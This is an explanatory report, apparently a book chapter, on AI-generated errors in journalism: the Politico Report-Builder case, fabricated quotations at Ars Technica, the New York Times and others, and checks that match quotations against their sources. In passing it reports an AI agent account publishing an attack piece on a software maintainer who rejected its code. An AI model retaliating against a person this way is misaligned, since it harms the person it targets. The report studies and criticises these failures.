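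### Politico and the Basket Weavers Guild

Politico, an American political news company, used AI in two products without having editors check the output. Its journalists' union, the PEN Guild, took the company to arbitration over both. Much of the public information about the case comes from the union, so its account of the ruling deserves some caution, although it quotes the arbitrator directly.

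The first product, Live Summaries, covered the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports the arbitrator's findings that Politico posted the summaries near the top of its homepage with no human editing, and that they contained factual errors and lacked context. According to Talking Biz News, the union had earlier complained that one summary misattributed political actions and used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars. The union alleged that Politico quietly removed these errors instead of publishing corrections.

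The second product, Report-Builder, was closer to a deep research system. Subscribers to Politico's expensive Pro service could request a report on a policy question and receive about 500 words drawn from Politico's journalism, with a headline and citations to articles by named reporters.

Staff tested Politico's AI tool by asking what two invented organizations, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, were lobbying Congress about. According to the answer reproduced in *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025), the weavers were worried about a data privacy proposal from the House Energy and Commerce Committee and wanted stronger consumer rights. The plumbers supposedly supported Senator Ted Cruz's No Tax on Tips Act because plumbers "often receive tips as part of their income".

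The paragraph about the weavers ended with a single numbered citation, which covered at least two kinds of claim. The cited article could well have reported that a House committee was drafting a privacy proposal, but the guild does not exist, so no article could have reported that it was lobbying against the proposal. The accurate material about Congress made the invented lobbying look like something a reporter had found out.

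This was a trick question from staff who were looking for a failure, but the right answer was that Politico's archive had nothing on either group. Real subscribers often ask questions that contain mistakes. A lobbyist who slightly misremembers the name of a trade association needs to hear that there is no record of it, because a fluent account of its priorities could leave them badly prepared for a meeting.

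Another report said Republicans in Indiana were considering a special session "with the potential overturning of Roe v. Wade", although the Supreme Court had overturned that ruling on abortion rights in 2022. Politico had broken the news of the decision before the court announced it. The sentence reads as if it came from an article published before the 2022 decision. If so, it may have been faithful to its source, and the system's mistake was to present an old article as current. Politico's product team later corrected this report.

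Politico's managers argued that none of this was newsroom output. The company compared Report-Builder to a search engine for its existing journalism and stressed to users that it was still in beta. At the arbitration hearing in July 2025, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz said the tool was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff didn't review the reports. *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) relays this testimony from Nieman Lab. Asked whether he would publish some of the faulty output on Politico's site, Schatz conceded that it "does not reflect reality". He also said, as quoted by MediaPost, "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article."

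The search engine comparison isn't convincing. A search for the Basket Weavers Guild would have returned no articles, or irrelevant ones that a subscriber could dismiss at a glance. Report-Builder wrote new sentences and attached Politico's name and its reporters' work to them. The other half of the argument is circular, because the lack of editing is its reason for not applying the standards that editing is meant to uphold.

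The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. Politico's contract with its journalists required 60 days' notice and negotiation before the company introduced AI tools that would materially affect their jobs. It also required human oversight and compliance with Politico's ethical standards when the company used AI in newsgathering. The arbitrator found that Politico had violated these terms with both products. He wrote that if accuracy and accountability are the baseline, then AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

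This was a decision about a contract, not a measurement of Report-Builder's accuracy. The examples show that the tool could make serious errors, but they came from journalists who were looking for errors, so they can't show how often an ordinary subscriber got a bad report. Politico said its subscribers were "thrilled" with the early results, but subscribers who hadn't read the underlying articles would have had trouble spotting the mistakes.

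In May 2026, after months of negotiation over the remedy, Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

### Kinds of error

Most errors in these programs fit into six types, which sometimes overlap. Apple's false alert, for example, invented an event and attributed the report to the BBC. The first four types in the table are visible in a single claim. Added opinion and lost context can be harder to see, because most of the words may come straight from the article.

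| Type of error | Example | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Date | A Bloomberg summary of a story about car tariffs | It gave the wrong timing for a broader round of tariffs, although the article was correct. |
| Figure | CNET's explainer on compound interest | It counted the saver's own $10,000 as earnings. The interest was $300. |
| Attribution | A Bloomberg summary of a story about steel mills | It said the United Steelworkers opposed the owner's plans, which was incorrect. |
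| Invented entity | Report-Builder's answer about the Basket Weavers Guild | It accepted a nonexistent group from the question and made up a lobbying campaign for it. |
| Added opinion | Scripts for the Washington Post's podcasts | They presented a source's view as the newspaper's own position. |
| Lost context | Report-Builder's report on abortion law in Indiana | It described the overturning of Roe v. Wade as a future possibility, years after the ruling. |

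## Why do invented quotations get into print?

A language model wrote the *Washington Post*'s podcast scripts and invented some of the quotes in them. Journalists writing under their own names have also published invented quotations after asking an AI tool for help with research, notes or a summary. Four such cases came to light in the first five months of 2026, at the American technology site Ars Technica, the *New York Times*, a blog by a former newspaper executive and the Danish newspaper *Berlingske*.

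### Ars Technica and the blog post

The Ars Technica case is the easiest to reconstruct because the reporter described what he did. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a Python charting library, rejected a code change from an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent. The account then posted an article attacking him, and he wrote about it on his blog.

Benj Edwards, Ars Technica's senior AI reporter, already had a draft about this and wanted to add material from Shambaugh's post. Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reprints his statement. He first tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract passages word for word, but its content rules blocked the text because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. From that exchange he ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words,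 which went into his outline notes as quotations, and he put them in the draft without checking them against the blog. He was working from bed with Covid and a fever at the time.

The article came out on Friday 13 February. It linked to Shambaugh's blog and quoted sentences he had never written. In one, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, he supposedly warned that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". That is a reasonable view for someone in his position, though rather bland. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, reproduces part of the real post, where Shambaugh wrote more bluntly that "an AI attempted to bully its way into your software by attacking my reputation".

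Ars Technica hadn't contacted Shambaugh, so he first saw the quotations when they were published. Before Edwards explained himself, Shambaugh guessed in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the writers had asked a chatbot for quotes and that it had made them up because his site blocks AI programs. If Edwards is right, ChatGPT had the text of the post, so supplying the source didn't prevent the error.

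Ars Technica took the article down the same day and apologized that weekend. Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that the site had dismissed Edwards. Having a co-author didn't provide a second check on the quotes. Edwards said Kyle Orland, who shared the byline, had trusted him to provide accurate ones.

### The *Times* and Pierre Poilievre

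On 14 April the *New York Times* published a story about Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister. It quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative opposition leader, on members of Parliament who had switched parties. *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that the quotation also ran on page A7 of the print edition and that the reporter was the paper's Canada bureau chief.

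The *Times* attributed the words to a speech in March. On 1 May it replaced them with words from a speech in April, and Tobitt reproduces both versions. In the false quotation, Poilievre calls the defectors "turncoats" and tells them to "resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow" (a by-election is a special vote to fill one seat). In the April speech, he argues that "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out".

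Both versions are angry, and in both Poilievre wants voters to have the final say. But demanding that politicians resign is different from proposing to let voters remove them, so a Canadian reader who wanted to know his policy would have got the wrong idea. In the false version he also insults the defectors, while in the real speech he complained of "dirty backroom Liberal deals by Mark Carney".

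The comparison is limited because the *Times* didn't say which of Poilievre's statements the AI tool had summarized. In a note, its editors wrote only that the remark was a summary of his views "that AI rendered as a quotation". If so, the quotation marks were already there when the reporter received the text. The editors added that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned.

The *Times* took 17 days to correct the quotation, although a reader seems to have questioned it on social media the day after publication. The paper had no further comment for the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). CJR reports that the paper sent its freelance contributors a reminder of its rules, although a bureau chief had made the mistake.

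### Vandermeersch's summaries

Peter Vandermeersch edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and later ran the Irish division of its owner, Mediahuis. By 2026 he was the company's fellow in journalism and society and wrote a blog about the news business. He used ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google tool to summarize long reports, then wrote his posts from the summaries.

Menno van den Bos, a freelance journalist, compared the posts with the publications they cited and found quotations he couldn't verify in 15 of 53 posts (28 percent). NRC published the results in March. According to Euronews (2026), seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had never made the statements. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch from his fellowship. Tobitt reports that Vandermeersch had noticed in late 2025 that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotations, but hadn't corrected them.

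Vandermeersch attributed quotations to eight people in a write-up of a special CJR issue on the future of journalism, and none of the eight appeared anywhere in the issue. In his apology, he wrote that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. One of the people he misquoted disagrees in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), writing that "these words could not have been paraphrased because they did not exist".

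Her argument is stronger, because a paraphrase needs an original. If Vandermeersch had removed the quotation marks, his readers would still have believed that eight people had contributed opinions to a project they weren't in. His explanation may fit some of the other posts better, but NRC's findings don't separate distorted quotations from those with no basis.

She also describes how long it takes to disprove a quotation. She spent "many minutes" looking for any occasion when she might have talked about "immersive knowledge". Google's AI search summary directed her to someone else's speech, which quoted her on a different subject. She could never search everything she had ever said. Vandermeersch could have checked the quotation far more easily by searching one magazine issue before publishing.

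### *Berlingske*'s missing article

Tobitt reports that a journalist at *Berlingske* used AI to summarize what experts had said in one of the paper's earlier articles, but the article wasn't included in the request. The tool produced a summary anyway, with made-up quotations and sources. *Berlingske* removed a seven-paragraph section, corrected two other quotations and suspended the journalist.

The paper's guidelines allowed AI for research and summaries but barred it from writing articles, and they required a journalist to work through its output. Tom Jensen, the editor-in-chief, said the journalist had clearly broken both rules. Looking for one of the quotations in the earlier article would have exposed the problem, and so would a program that required an attached text before starting. Evaluators can test whether a program has this safeguard by leaving out a source.

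### Why the quotations looked right

In most of these cases, much of the information around the quotation was genuine. Poilievre leads the opposition and gave a speech on the subject. Shambaugh has a blog, and the link to it worked. The opinions were roughly what the speakers might have said. An editor who checked the name, the job title and the link would have found nothing wrong.

An invented speaker is easier to catch than an invented quotation from a real person. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1265* concerns a story by the Norwegian news agency NTB about a security report from the telecoms company Telenor. The story reportedly contained five fabricated quotations and a "security director" who didn't exist. A call to Telenor's press office would have shown that there was no such director. If she had been real, a hurried reporter might have confirmed that she worked there and not checked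 the quotations.

The models failed to preserve the wording. A language model can copy a sentence exactly or write a new one with much the same meaning, and the two look alike. News articles are full of politicians' opinions in quotation marks, so it isn't surprising that a model asked about those opinions sometimes produces quotation marks too.

Reporters are used to trusting quotation marks in their notes, because when they type notes from a document, the marks show which words they copied. But a chatbot can put quotation marks around words that don't appear in the document. Edwards and the *Times* reporter seem to have treated a chatbot's notes like notes they had typed themselves, and after that the quotation looked like any other.

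A direct quotation is a claim about both a speaker's position and their exact words. A source passage that expresses the same idea in other words can establish that Poilievre said the defectors should face the voters, but not that he used those words. The usual entailment test isn't designed to check exact wording because it allows rewording, so a model judge that compares meanings may accept a good paraphrase inside quotation marks. For a direct quotation, the evidence span in the source has to contain the same words.

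Ordinary editing doesn't help much either, because editors mostly read for sense and style. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, describes how his book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes but still contained 26 faulty quotations.

### Searching for the exact words

A newsroom can catch invented quotations with a simple check. When a reporter or an agent reads a source, the newsroom saves the text with its address and the time. Before publication, someone searches the saved text for the quoted words. A short program can do this for every quotation in an article, without a language model.

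The program needs a list of permitted edits, since honest quotations often differ slightly from the source. It can ignore line breaks, extra spaces, quotation mark style and a capital letter at the start. Where an ellipsis marks omitted words, the program splits the quotation and looks for each part, in order and within the same passage. It does the same with square brackets, which mark words the writer has substituted. A quotation fails if it differs in any other way or if there is no saved source. The second rule would have stopped the *Berlingske* summary.

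The table shows what would happen if a newsroom had saved Shambaugh's real post and a reporter submitted five quotations attributed to it. Ars Technica published the last one, and the other four use or alter sentences that Willison reproduces.

| Quotation in the draft | Result of the search | What the editor should do |
|---|---|---|
| "an AI attempted to bully its way into your software" | Found | Confirm the speaker, date and context. |
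| "an AI attempted to bully its way into [the] software" | Both parts found, in order | Check that "[the]" is a fair replacement for "your". |
| "an AI tried to bully its way into your software" | Not found | Restore "attempted" or remove the quotation marks. |
| "I ... know of a prior incident" | Both parts found, in order | Reject it. The missing word is "don't". |
| "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace" | Not found | Remove it and ask the reporter where it came from. |

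The program should reject even "tried", because a looser rule, such as accepting anything 90 percent the same as the source, could let through a quotation that reverses the source's meaning. Shambaugh wrote, in an 18-word clause, that he didn't know of an earlier incident of this kind. Without "don't", the clause is 94 percent the same and means the opposite. Exact matching will produce some annoying failures over trivial differences, but a reporter can fix each one by copying the words again.

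Once the program has found the words, a person still has to confirm who said them, when, and what they were talking about. Willison's page, for example, contains his own comments, passages from Shambaugh and a message from the AI agent's account. The sentence "Judge the code, not the coder" comes from the agent's message, but a program searching the page would find it even if the draft attributed it to Shambaugh.

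To complain about the Ars Technica article, Shambaugh reproduced one of its false quotations in a later post on his own blog, above a line explaining that Ars Technica was misquoting him. A program that searched the whole blog would find the quotation and might approve it, so the program has to search only the post the reporter is citing, and an editor has to read the lines around the match.

Dates matter for the same reason. The *Times* attributed its false quotation to a March speech and took the replacement from one in April. If a reporter had used the real words but kept the March date, a search of the March speech alone would have exposed the error, but a search across all of Poilievre's speeches would have found the words and missed the wrong date.

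### Where matching fails

A simple search can't verify a translated quotation, because the translated words don't appear in the source. Jensen, the *Berlingske* editor, spoke in Danish, and Tobitt quotes him in English with a note that Google did the translation. The best a newsroom can do is save the original sentence beside the translation, search the source for the original, and have someone who reads both languages compare the two. The check on the English wording then depends on that person's judgement.

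Spoken quotations are also difficult to check. Poilievre was speaking aloud, so the program needs a transcript, and the person or software that made it may have misheard him. If software made it, the newsroom is checking one machine's text against another's. A reporter can save the time at which the words occur in the recording, so that an editor only has to listen to a few seconds. When the sole record is a reporter's handwritten notes from a phone call, a match confirms only that the reporter copied the notes correctly.

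Ellipses let a writer reverse what someone said even when every piece of the quotation passes the program's check, as the missing "don't" shows. The program can't determine whether an omission is fair, but it can reduce the danger by showing the editor every word the writer left out and by rejecting fragments of only one or two words.

Checking that quoted words appear in the source also can't catch an accurate quotation that misleads. Suppose a headline read "Poilievre on defectors: 'throw them out'". Those three words are in the April speech. Many readers would assume that he wanted Parliament to expel the members, but he was describing a petition by their constituents. A summary that copies accurate sentences can leave a false impression in the same way, and an editor has to read the passage to notice it.

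Finally, the saved source may contain an invented quotation. The "turncoats" remark attributed to Poilievre was on the *Times* website for 17 days, and anyone who copied it from there could have found an exact match in the saved article. The search is much more useful when the saved text is the speech, interview or post in which the person first used the words. If the reporter has only another outlet's story, the article should attribute the quotation to that outlet.

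### Ars Technica's new rule

CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) observes that news organizations are left to decide their own rules on AI. Ars Technica's updated guidelines, which Tobitt quotes, ban reporters from using AI tools to "generate, extract, or summarise" material attributed to a named source. Reporters must get that material from "direct engagement" with interviews, transcripts, published statements or documents. The rule also covers paraphrases and descriptions of someone's views.

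Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, said the article broke the site's existing rule against publishing unlabelled AI-generated material. Edwards accepted the blame for the quotations but said that people had written the article's text and that he had wanted the tool only to list references. The existing rule left open whether using the tool was itself a breach. Under the new rule, he would have been in breach as soon as he used the extraction tool for quotations.

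Fintan O'Toole, a former colleague of Vandermeersch, goes further. According to CJR's summary of his *Irish Times* column, he concluded that there is no effective "responsible use of AI" in this type of journalism. The four cases give that view some support, because none of the tasks was especially demanding. Aftermath points out that Shambaugh's post was only a couple of pages long. Edwards could have copied the sentences himself in less time than it took to try two AI tools.

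A ban is weak because nobody can tell from a finished article whether the reporter obeyed it. *Berlingske* had rules, and so did Mediahuis, whose chief executive, Gert Ysebaert, told The Journal that the company applied strict ones, with human oversight. A reporter who is ill and rushing to finish is probably the most likely to ignore a rule, and most needs a check that runs whether or not they follow it.

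Mandatory matching has the advantage of testing the quotation itself, however the reporter obtained it. It would have stopped the false sentences at Ars Technica, and at the *Times* if the paper had saved a transcript of the March speech. It also catches human typing errors and permits a use of AI that seems worth keeping. A reporter with 800 pages of court filings could ask a model to find the relevant passages, then use the program to confirm that the quoted words appear in the filings.

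But matching exact words against a source can't verify paraphrases. If Edwards had written, without quotation marks, that Shambaugh expected human intent to become harder to trace, there would have been no quotation to check. Ars Technica's rule covers that sentence, which is the strongest reason to have the rule.

Newsrooms should probably require every direct quotation to match its source, whether a person or a model selected it, and hold back any that doesn't. If they do, a ban on AI extraction adds little protection for quotations from written sources, provided the reporter also reads the surrounding passage. Ars Technica's ban still makes sense for paraphrases and descriptions of someone's views, because the only way to check those is to read what the person said.

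## How do newsrooms verify copy, and what gets past them?

*Berlingske* required a journalist to review anything an AI tool produced, but it still printed the invented quotations. Newsrooms mean very different things by checking. At a few magazines, a second person traces every phrase to its source, which can take weeks. At many newspapers, an editor reads the story and asks about whatever looks odd.

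### From the reporter's notes to the corrections column

The reporter checks the copy first. For the invented sentence about Harrow Mills' earnings, that means reopening the press release and checking the name, quarter, type of income, amount and percentage against it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Fact-checking 101* suggests highlighting the text of an electronic draft and removing the highlighting from each fact after confirming it. Anything still highlighted at the end needs more work.

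An editor then questions the draft. By asking why profit rose, the editor might learn of the $10 million warehouse sale that the sentence leaves out. But editors often have only the draft to go on, so they won't question a wrong figure that sounds reasonable. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reporters are now usually the only people who fact-check their own stories, though lawyers may have the final say.

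Magazine fact-checkers check copy against its sources. In Nieman Storyboard (2025), a former checker at the fitness magazine *Shape* describes how she did this when manuscripts were on paper. The verifiable facts and quotations in each manuscript were highlighted and numbered, and each number referred to a document or a person she could phone. She called those people and went through everything with them, starting with the spelling of their names.

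In *Word by Word, Line by Line*, Rolzhausen (2023) describes how she checked part of "What ISIS Really Wants", Graeme Wood's 2015 article in *The Atlantic* about the Islamic State. She read it several times, went over the sources with Wood and asked what worried him most. Then she underlined every fact in red pencil and called the people in the story, including Musa Cerantonio, an Australian known for guiding foreigners who wanted to join the group.

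In the draft, Wood attributed one claim to Cerantonio's friends, but Cerantonio told Rolzhausen that it came from someone he knew through chat rooms, and Wood changed the line. Wood had also written that the group's leaders would "remove themselves from Islam" if they failed to appoint a caliphate. Cerantonio had told him this, so the sentence would have passed an entailment test against Wood's notes. But a preacher who supported the group and a Princeton scholar both thought the wording was too strong, and Cerantonio softened it when Rolzhausen asked him directly.

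Mission Investigate, a Swedish public television program, traces every verifiable piece of information to a source in a session of up to a day. In a guide for GIJN, its former executive producer, Nils Hanson, recommends having a colleague argue against the story from start to finish. He also pays attention to small differences in wording, because "He remembers nothing" is hard to verify, while "He says he remembers nothing" needs only proof that he said it. The team also asks whether the facts it left out would change the picture.

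Rolzhausen says all this takes a few hours for a very short article and weeks or even months for a complex one with legal risks, which is too long for most daily news.

After publication, a standards editor or someone in a similar role handles complaints, and must decide whether the complaint is right, fix the text and tell readers what changed. In 2009 the *Washington Post*'s ombudsman found hundreds of unanswered correction requests, a few of them from 2004. Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, recounts this in an essay in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*. The *Post* reduced the backlog after summoning 30 editors and other staff for "remedial training".

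### How often people get it wrong

Maier's surveys are the best guide to how often newspapers made mistakes before they used AI. Researchers clipped local stories from American dailies, sent each one to a person named in it and asked that person to mark any errors. The method goes back to 1936. Jonathan Stray reproduces a table of these surveys, in which the share of stories with errors ranges from 41 to 61 percent.

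The 61 percent comes from Maier's 2005 study and appears to count both factual errors and misleading material. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) separates the two for 3,287 stories from 14 American papers. Respondents reported at least one factual error in 48 percent of the stories and something misleading, even if technically correct, in 46.5 percent.

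| Problem reported | Share of the American stories |
|---|---|
| Essential information missing | 27.9% |
| Quotation distorted | 21.3% |
| Misquotation | 21.0% |
| Story sensationalized | 18.3% |
| Wrong headline | 14.7% |
| Wrong number | 12.9% |
| Misspelling | 10.0% |
| Wrong job title | 8.5% |
| Wrong name | 3.4% |
| Wrong date | 2.2% |

Most of these were small mistakes. On a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), the average factual error scored 2.8. Respondents most often blamed the reporter's poor understanding of the subject, citing it in 26 percent of the flawed stories. They blamed wrong information from a source in only 0.9 percent, but that figure may be too low because the respondents were themselves the sources.

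The American respondents weren't neutral judges of quotations either, since someone who regrets a remark may sincerely remember saying something milder. Porlezza and colleagues cite earlier research in which reporters often insisted that their work was accurate. They also cite an Irish study whose researchers fact-checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29, or 54 percent. The sample is small, but it suggests that at least some of the American respondents' complaints were justified.

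These figures aren't directly comparable with the 7 percent error rate that Lou Ferrara gave for the AP's earnings stories before automation, or the 1 percent failure rate that Bloomberg's statement implied for its AI summaries. The surveys sent stories to the people in them with a six-page questionnaire, and neither company described doing this. The surveys also measured factual accuracy, not faithfulness to a source. So their much higher error rates don't mean that Bloomberg's summaries are some 50 times better than newspaper reporting.

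### One correction for every 53 flawed stories

Maier then studied whether newspapers corrected the errors. According to Slate, the study covered 3,600 stories from ten papers. About 69 percent of the people contacted replied, and they identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers had corrected 23 of those stories, or 1.9 percent. The best paper corrected 4.2 percent.

One reason is that people rarely complain. Only about one in ten told the newspaper about the error. Maier found that the rest often thought it too trivial or expected a complaint to achieve nothing, and a few feared reprisals. Those who expected nothing were mostly right, since the 130 people who did complain got four corrections between them.

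The number of corrections also depends on how hard a newsroom looks for errors. The *New York Times* averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate's columnist argues that the paper had become better at inviting complaints, not worse at reporting. When National Public Radio adopted a stricter corrections policy, it published almost as many corrections in a month as in the previous two years. This roughly 20-fold increase in the monthly rate presumably came from the new policy rather than from more careless reporting.

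Published corrections therefore give only a minimum count of errors. If Bloomberg corrected its summaries at the rate Maier found, its three dozen corrections would imply about 1,900 flawed summaries. That falls within the range of 740 to 3,700 implied by Bloomberg's 1 percent failure rate, but the agreement could easily be a coincidence, because Maier's ratio comes from local newspaper stories of two decades ago.

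### The rewrite desk in Cleveland

Reporters normally gather material, write it up and hand the draft to an editor. Writing is a kind of check, because the reporter has to go back to the notes for each sentence and may notice something missing. When a language model writes the draft, that check is lost unless someone compares the draft with the notes afterwards.

Cleveland.com, the online home of Ohio's *Plain Dealer*, set up an AI "rewrite desk" in January 2026. In *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human*, Oremus and Nover (2026) describe how it works. A reporter types up notes and quotations and sends them to an editor, who prompts an AI tool to turn them into an article. The editor reviews the draft and returns it to the reporter for a final check. Hannah Drown, who covers Lorain County, used the desk for a 600-word article on the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers.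 Simpler jobs may involve only rewriting a press release.

This arrangement is fairly sensible because the last person to read the article is the reporter, who did the interviews and can check it against the notes. According to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), the staff have learned that the tool is most likely to get quotations wrong. Misquotations are also the easiest errors to catch, since the reporter can search the notes for the exact words.

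Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told CJR that some errors had come up but none had reached publication. The desk had been running for only about six weeks, and so few people report the errors they find that the absence of known mistakes isn't strong evidence that none were published.

Chris Quinn, the paper's editor, told Oremus and Nover that reporters covering the outlying counties are expected to file four stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves two hours per story for the reporting, the notes and the final check. If three reporters each filed four, the rewrite editor would have 40 minutes to prompt, edit and verify each story. Atassi, however, said reporters produce as many stories a week as before and have gained a day for reporting in the field.

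Anonymous staff disagreed about the quality of the checks. One said the AI stories had minimal guardrails despite the newspaper's claims of thorough editing. Quinn replied that a reporter and an editor review every story. *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Kaitlin Durbin's name appeared on an AI story about a county official stepping down while she was on her honeymoon in September 2026. Durbin hadn't checked the facts, though someone else may have.

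### Ten minutes at *Fortune*

Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* profile of Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at the business magazine *Fortune* who has written more than 600 AI-assisted stories. He gives an AI tool press releases or analysts' notes, or sometimes just a headline he has thought of, and edits the draft before publishing it. He published seven stories on one Wednesday in February. An article about Disney's new chief executive took ten minutes to get online.

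Lichtenberg does check the information against the original documents and contact companies for comment, but he admits that this is less thorough than magazine fact-checking. Seven stories in an eight-hour day averages just under 70 minutes each, so ten minutes may be unusual. Even 70 minutes is much less than the few hours *The Atlantic* spends just checking a very short article.

Starting from a headline seems riskier. If the headline is wrong, a model asked to write the article may make up plausible support for it, much as Politico's tool made up a lobbying campaign for the Basket Weavers Guild. The editor then has to question his own headline as well as the draft.

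*Fortune hires Lichtenberg to test AI* (Roush, 2025) quotes a *Fortune* staff memo that requires human oversight "at every stage before publication". No error rate for stories produced under this policy appears to be public, so it's hard to know how well the oversight works.

### Why reviewers miss errors

There seems to be no published controlled experiment on working editors who check AI-written news drafts. In a useful experiment, researchers would plant errors in the drafts, give only some editors the source material, and count how many errors each group caught. Without such an experiment, explanations for failed reviews come from individual cases, in which several things usually went wrong at once.

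Editors probably trust a fluent draft more. They learn to slow down at a clumsy sentence or a figure that doesn't fit, because these often mean the reporter was rushed or confused. A language model can write a smooth sentence whether or not its source supports it, so these warning signs are less useful in its copy. An editor can also ask a human reporter, "How do you know?" and expect an answer based on what the reporter saw or read. A model asked the same question may generate an explanation unrelated to where the sentence came from.

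Editors also tend to check a draft against what they already know. CNET's human editors approved a compound interest explainer with basic mistakes, even though CNET had promised topical expertise. Knowledge helps editors catch wildly wrong claims, but they need the source to check the date of a council vote or a sheriff's exact words. Maier's essay reports that error rates fall markedly when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence and when newsrooms hold people accountable for mistakes.

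Some publishers are increasing their output while cutting the staff needed to recheck it. McClatchy, which owns 30 American newspapers, introduced a "Content Scaling Agent" in 2026 that mostly turns its journalists' articles into summaries. That September it laid off ten of the 18 reporters at the *Idaho Statesman* and three of its four editors, according to *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Reporters across the chain had already demanded that their names stay off the AI articles, and many of its newsrooms used editors' names instead, which is less reassuring when a newsroom has only one editor left.

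Errors can get through even when the texts are short and the newsroom has planned carefully. The *Daily Beast* set up guardrails when it tried using AI to write its "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that an error still got through.

### The summer reading list that nobody read

Sometimes errors get through because no one reviews the copy. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* distributed "Heat Index", a summer supplement whose list of 15 recommended books included ten that did not exist.

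Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had put the supplement together in February for King Features, a Hearst-owned company that supplies content to newspapers. He used AI and didn't check the results. "I should have taken more time," he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). King Features sold the supplement to a "handful" of publications, and whatever checks it made didn't catch the imaginary books.

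The *Sun-Times* newsroom never reviewed the supplement because the circulation department had licensed it. In a statement quoted in Popverse, the paper acknowledged this and blamed a freelancer who had used "an AI agent". An executive at the paper's owner told 404 Media (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*) that the company had historically not reviewed inserts it bought. That practice may have worked well enough when a person had to find 15 books to recommend. An editor could have caught the problem in perhaps a quarter of an hour by looking up the titles in a library catalogue.

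Newspapers published some copy without review long before they had language models. John Russial surveyed 155 American newspapers and found that only half always copyedited the stories they posted online. A quarter of the larger papers never did. A policy requiring human review of AI text has little effect on material from departments or suppliers it doesn't cover.

### When the reporter is the only witness

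Even an excellent checking department depends on its sources of evidence. The German news magazine *Der Spiegel* had dozens of full-time fact-checkers, yet in December 2018 it disclosed that Claas Relotius, one of its star reporters, had invented people, scenes and quotations in more than a dozen articles.

Some of his inventions were easy to check. In a 2017 article about Fergus Falls, Minnesota, he wrote that the city administrator had never seen the ocean. Two residents who went through the article themselves pointed out that the administrator had. A call to the administrator, like the one Rolzhausen made to Cerantonio, would have been enough to catch the error.

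Other scenes give a checker much less evidence. Suppose a reporter describes a conversation with a stranger in an empty bar and gives only her first name. The checker can confirm that the bar exists and was open that evening. The reporter's notes will match the article, but a reporter who invented the conversation could have invented the notes too. A language model could turn those notes into a story that is completely faithful to them, and a rewrite desk comparing the two would find nothing wrong.

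Recordings and photographs help verify a reporter's account, as does sending a second reporter. Juan Moreno exposed his colleague Relotius while they were sharing a byline on a story about an armed group patrolling the Arizona-Mexico border. Moreno doubted Relotius's part of the story, so he tracked down two of the men in it, and both said they had never met Relotius. Few newsrooms would pay for a second reporter to repeat the first one's trip, and doing so wouldn't help when the source is a stranger nobody can find.

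First-person essays are even harder to verify, and AI has made them easy to fake. *Business Insider* published two under the name "Margaux Blanchard", then removed them in August 2025 when it learned that they appeared to be AI-written. TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* cites a spokesperson as saying that the site couldn't verify the author's identity or veracity. In 2026 the *Mississippi Free Press* admitted to publishing an AI-written column by another fake author. Tobitt reports that the writer hadn't seemed suspicious until an invoice arrived in a different name.

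## What do format, link and freshness checks miss?

A report can pass format, link and freshness checks and still misstate every source it cites. The checks do catch real faults, and software can run them without a person. Operators are tempted to rely on them because an AI agent produces a long cited report in minutes, while tracing every phrase to its source can take a magazine checker days.

### Faults that the cheap checks catch

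A format check catches missing and malformed citations, which is enough to expose some models' failures. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, Pixtral Large, an open-source model, produced valid citations for only 17 percent of the research questions, and Llama 4 Maverick for 30 percent. The leading commercial models did so for between 83 and 100 percent, so their citations would seldom fail this check.

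A link check catches dead and invented addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 web addresses that ten AI systems had cited in answering 100 research questions. If a page didn't load but the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had a copy, they concluded that the page had since disappeared. If the archive had no copy, they counted the address as invented. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of the addresses didn't load, and 3 to 13 percent had apparently never existed.

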